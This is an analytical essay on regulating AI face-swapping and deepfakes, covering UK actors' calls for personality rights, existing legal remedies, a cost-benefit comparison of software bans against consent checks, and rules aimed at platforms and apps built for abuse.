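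In their open letter of 30 November 2026, actors asked the British Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, for broader protection through "personality rights" over a person's voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. The signatories, who included Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and Emma Thompson, wanted these rights for politicians and the public as well as performers. Equity, which organised the letter, counted more than 5,000 of its members among the signatories, while Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*, put the total above 6,000. Equity (2026) had asked for the same rights earlier in the year, after Nandy promised to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images". The A.V. Club reported that the letter came while Equity's film and television members were voting on a new agreement with producers that covers digital scanning.

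The law already gives performers some protection, although Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) quotes the letter as saying, "Currently, there are no protections in place." Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. A celebrity can also sue over a false endorsement, as Rihanna did successfully over a T-shirt sold by Topshop. Lewis Silkin's *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers* suggested, as a fallback, using the right under data protection law to have personal data erased.

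The actors have a stronger case about their own performances. The law firm Lewis Silkin called it a grey area whether performers can stop a synthetic performance that reproduces their voice or likeness, because British law protects recordings of a performance and a generated imitation may not count as a copy of one. An unknown actor whose likeness is used in an unauthorised drama may have no endorsement to protect, and the use is not sexual, but a personality right would give her a claim. The wording of that right matters for filmmakers, because a right over "mannerisms" could cover an impressionist unless the law has a clear exception for satire. The British actors who signed presumably include people who have played real politicians.

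### The argument from value

Some producers and developers argue that face swapping is too useful in film and advertising for governments to restrict the software. The argument needs these premises:

1. The software is very valuable to legitimate users.
2. Legitimate users rely on the same tools as abusers.
3. A restriction on those tools would therefore destroy much of the value.
4. The harm that the restriction prevented would be smaller than the value lost.

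There is good evidence that face swapping is valuable, although nobody has measured its value well. The savings on effects are real but poorly documented, and *Étoile* probably benefited more from what face swapping allowed it to show than from what it saved.

The tools do overlap. Afterparty used Faceswap on *Étoile*. Wētā FX's researchers cited both Faceswap and DeepFaceLab, which Clark and Lewandowsky used to make their false confession video. LivingSwap, the method designed for films, relies on Inswapper.

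The overlap is smaller among the largest companies. Wētā and Disney have their own systems and researchers and could manage without public code, but a company the size of Afterparty might not. A ban on distributing face-swapping software would therefore hurt small effects companies most, and could leave the large ones with less competition.

Open-source code also cannot be recalled. In 2023 the developer of roop, a program built on Inswapper that needs one photo of a person, stopped working on it, but other programmers continued with their own copies. A government ban on such programs would remove the lawful users first, because studios would delete them at the insistence of their lawyers and insurers, while scammers would keep them.

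This makes the third premise true of an outright ban but not of every restriction. Let V be the yearly value of the software to legitimate users and H the yearly harm from abuse. If a rule destroys a share v of the value and prevents a share h of the harm, it is worth having when

h × H > v × V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software's legitimate use is worth 100 (V) and its abuse does 20 in harm (H). A ban that drove away half the legitimate use and a tenth of the abuse would lose 50 in value and prevent 2 in harm. Requiring apps that run on a company's own servers to check for consent might lose 1 per cent of the value and prevent 30 per cent of the harm, which is 1 in value lost and 6 in harm prevented. That rule would do more good than harm, even though the software is worth five times as much as the harm it does. A high value therefore counts strongly against a rule only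 if the rule gets in the way of legitimate users.

Studios and viewers get the value V, while the harm H falls mostly on women in sexual deepfakes and people deceived by scams, who gain nothing from a cheaper stunt. A critic could therefore object to putting V and H on one scale at all. The difference in who is affected is a good reason to give H more weight, but this strengthens the case for consent checks much more than the case for a ban. Even with H given ten times the weight, the ban above would prevent harm worth 20 and lose value worth 50.

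### How much would consent checks cost professionals?

A union production already needs signed consent for a scan, and its contract sets out when it can use a double. Showing those documents to an effects company or software supplier would take minutes. The IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service for small businesses, tells companies that use generative AI to make sure they have consent for people's voices, images and performances. Nick Lynes, whose company makes software that changes dialogue after filming, told a House of Commons committee that it also had a product to protect artists' rights. Suppliers have an interest in describing their own tools as responsible, but the product's existence suggests that some customers want it.

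Not every professional use has consent. Framestore did not need the Queen's permission for Channel 4's satirical Christmas message, and its demonstration with Boris Johnson and Donald Trump used photographs of them without their participation. Requiring signed consent for every face swap would block lawful satire, but letting users skip the requirement by ticking a box marked "satire" would let scammers skip it too. The best compromise is probably to require proof of consent by default and have a person review the exceptions, which costs more but affects few films.

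Since January 2023, China has had a light restriction on face-editing services, which must prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face they are editing. In 2025 a short drama still used Dilraba Dilmurat's face without permission. This one case does not show that the rule failed, because nobody knows how many people the prompt discouraged. But a prompt only reminds users of the law. A stronger check would require the person whose face is being used to record a short statement on camera, which a hired actor could easily do but a scammer would struggle to get from someone like Tom Hanks.

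Such a check works only on services that a company runs itself, because anyone who downloads the code can delete it. It could still stop a lot of abuse, since many abusers want something easy. In January 2026 users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in ordinary photographs, until X blocked such edits after a public outcry. They needed neither a face-swapping program nor any skill. The propaganda videos with Synthesia's avatars and the altered interview with Jamie Lee Curtis did not need a face swap onto a double either. Rules aimed only at the software that film companies use would not have covered any of these cases.

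### Who pays for each kind of rule

| Rule applies to | Example | Who bears most of the cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a face | Right of publicity, California's law on dead performers | The victim, who has to find and sue someone | Anonymous and foreign culprits |
| Platforms | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Websites, and users who lose lawful posts | Private messages, new uploads |
| Apps built for abuse | The NO FAKES Act's rule on products | The apps' makers | General apps that people misuse |
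| All tools | The EU's marking duty, China's consent prompt | Every developer, with small ones hit hardest | Copies already downloaded |

Rules on misuse ask very little of professional filmmakers, who only have to keep the promises they have made. They work best against defendants who can be found and can pay damages, such as drama producers or advertisers. The platform rules are needed as well because rules on misuse are nearly useless against someone who uploads fake adverts from a new account each week.

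Bans are easiest to justify for apps built for abuse. A film studio has no use for an app that undresses strangers, so banning it takes nothing useful from the industry. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites that offered this service, and several later went offline. The EU's 2026 amendment added AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent to its list of banned practices, and the British government promised in December 2025 to ban these apps too. Operators can move abroad or change names, so prosecutors will have to keep bringing new cases. Prosecutors can also put pressure on the app stores and payment companies that the operators depend on.

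A ban on apps built for abuse needs a test that exempts general-purpose tools. The test in the NO FAKES Act covers an app's design, other uses and marketing. This seems sensible, but an operator could call an undressing app a "fashion tool", so courts would have to look at how customers use it.

The best case for restricting the tools themselves concerns unreleased models, because a laboratory can still decide whether to publish them, while DeepFaceLab is already public and cannot be recalled. Withholding a better model would do little to prevent convincing fakes of famous people, since people have already used DeepFaceLab to make a fake confession that viewers believed as readily as the real one. It could matter more for ordinary people. DeepFaceLab needs thousands of pictures of its target, which exist for a film star but often not for a schoolteacher, while newer models need only one or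 a handful. But Inswapper, which also needs only one, is already public, so withholding a better model would protect the schoolteacher only from higher-quality fakes. It would also deny small effects companies the improvements in head shape and profile views that they need most.
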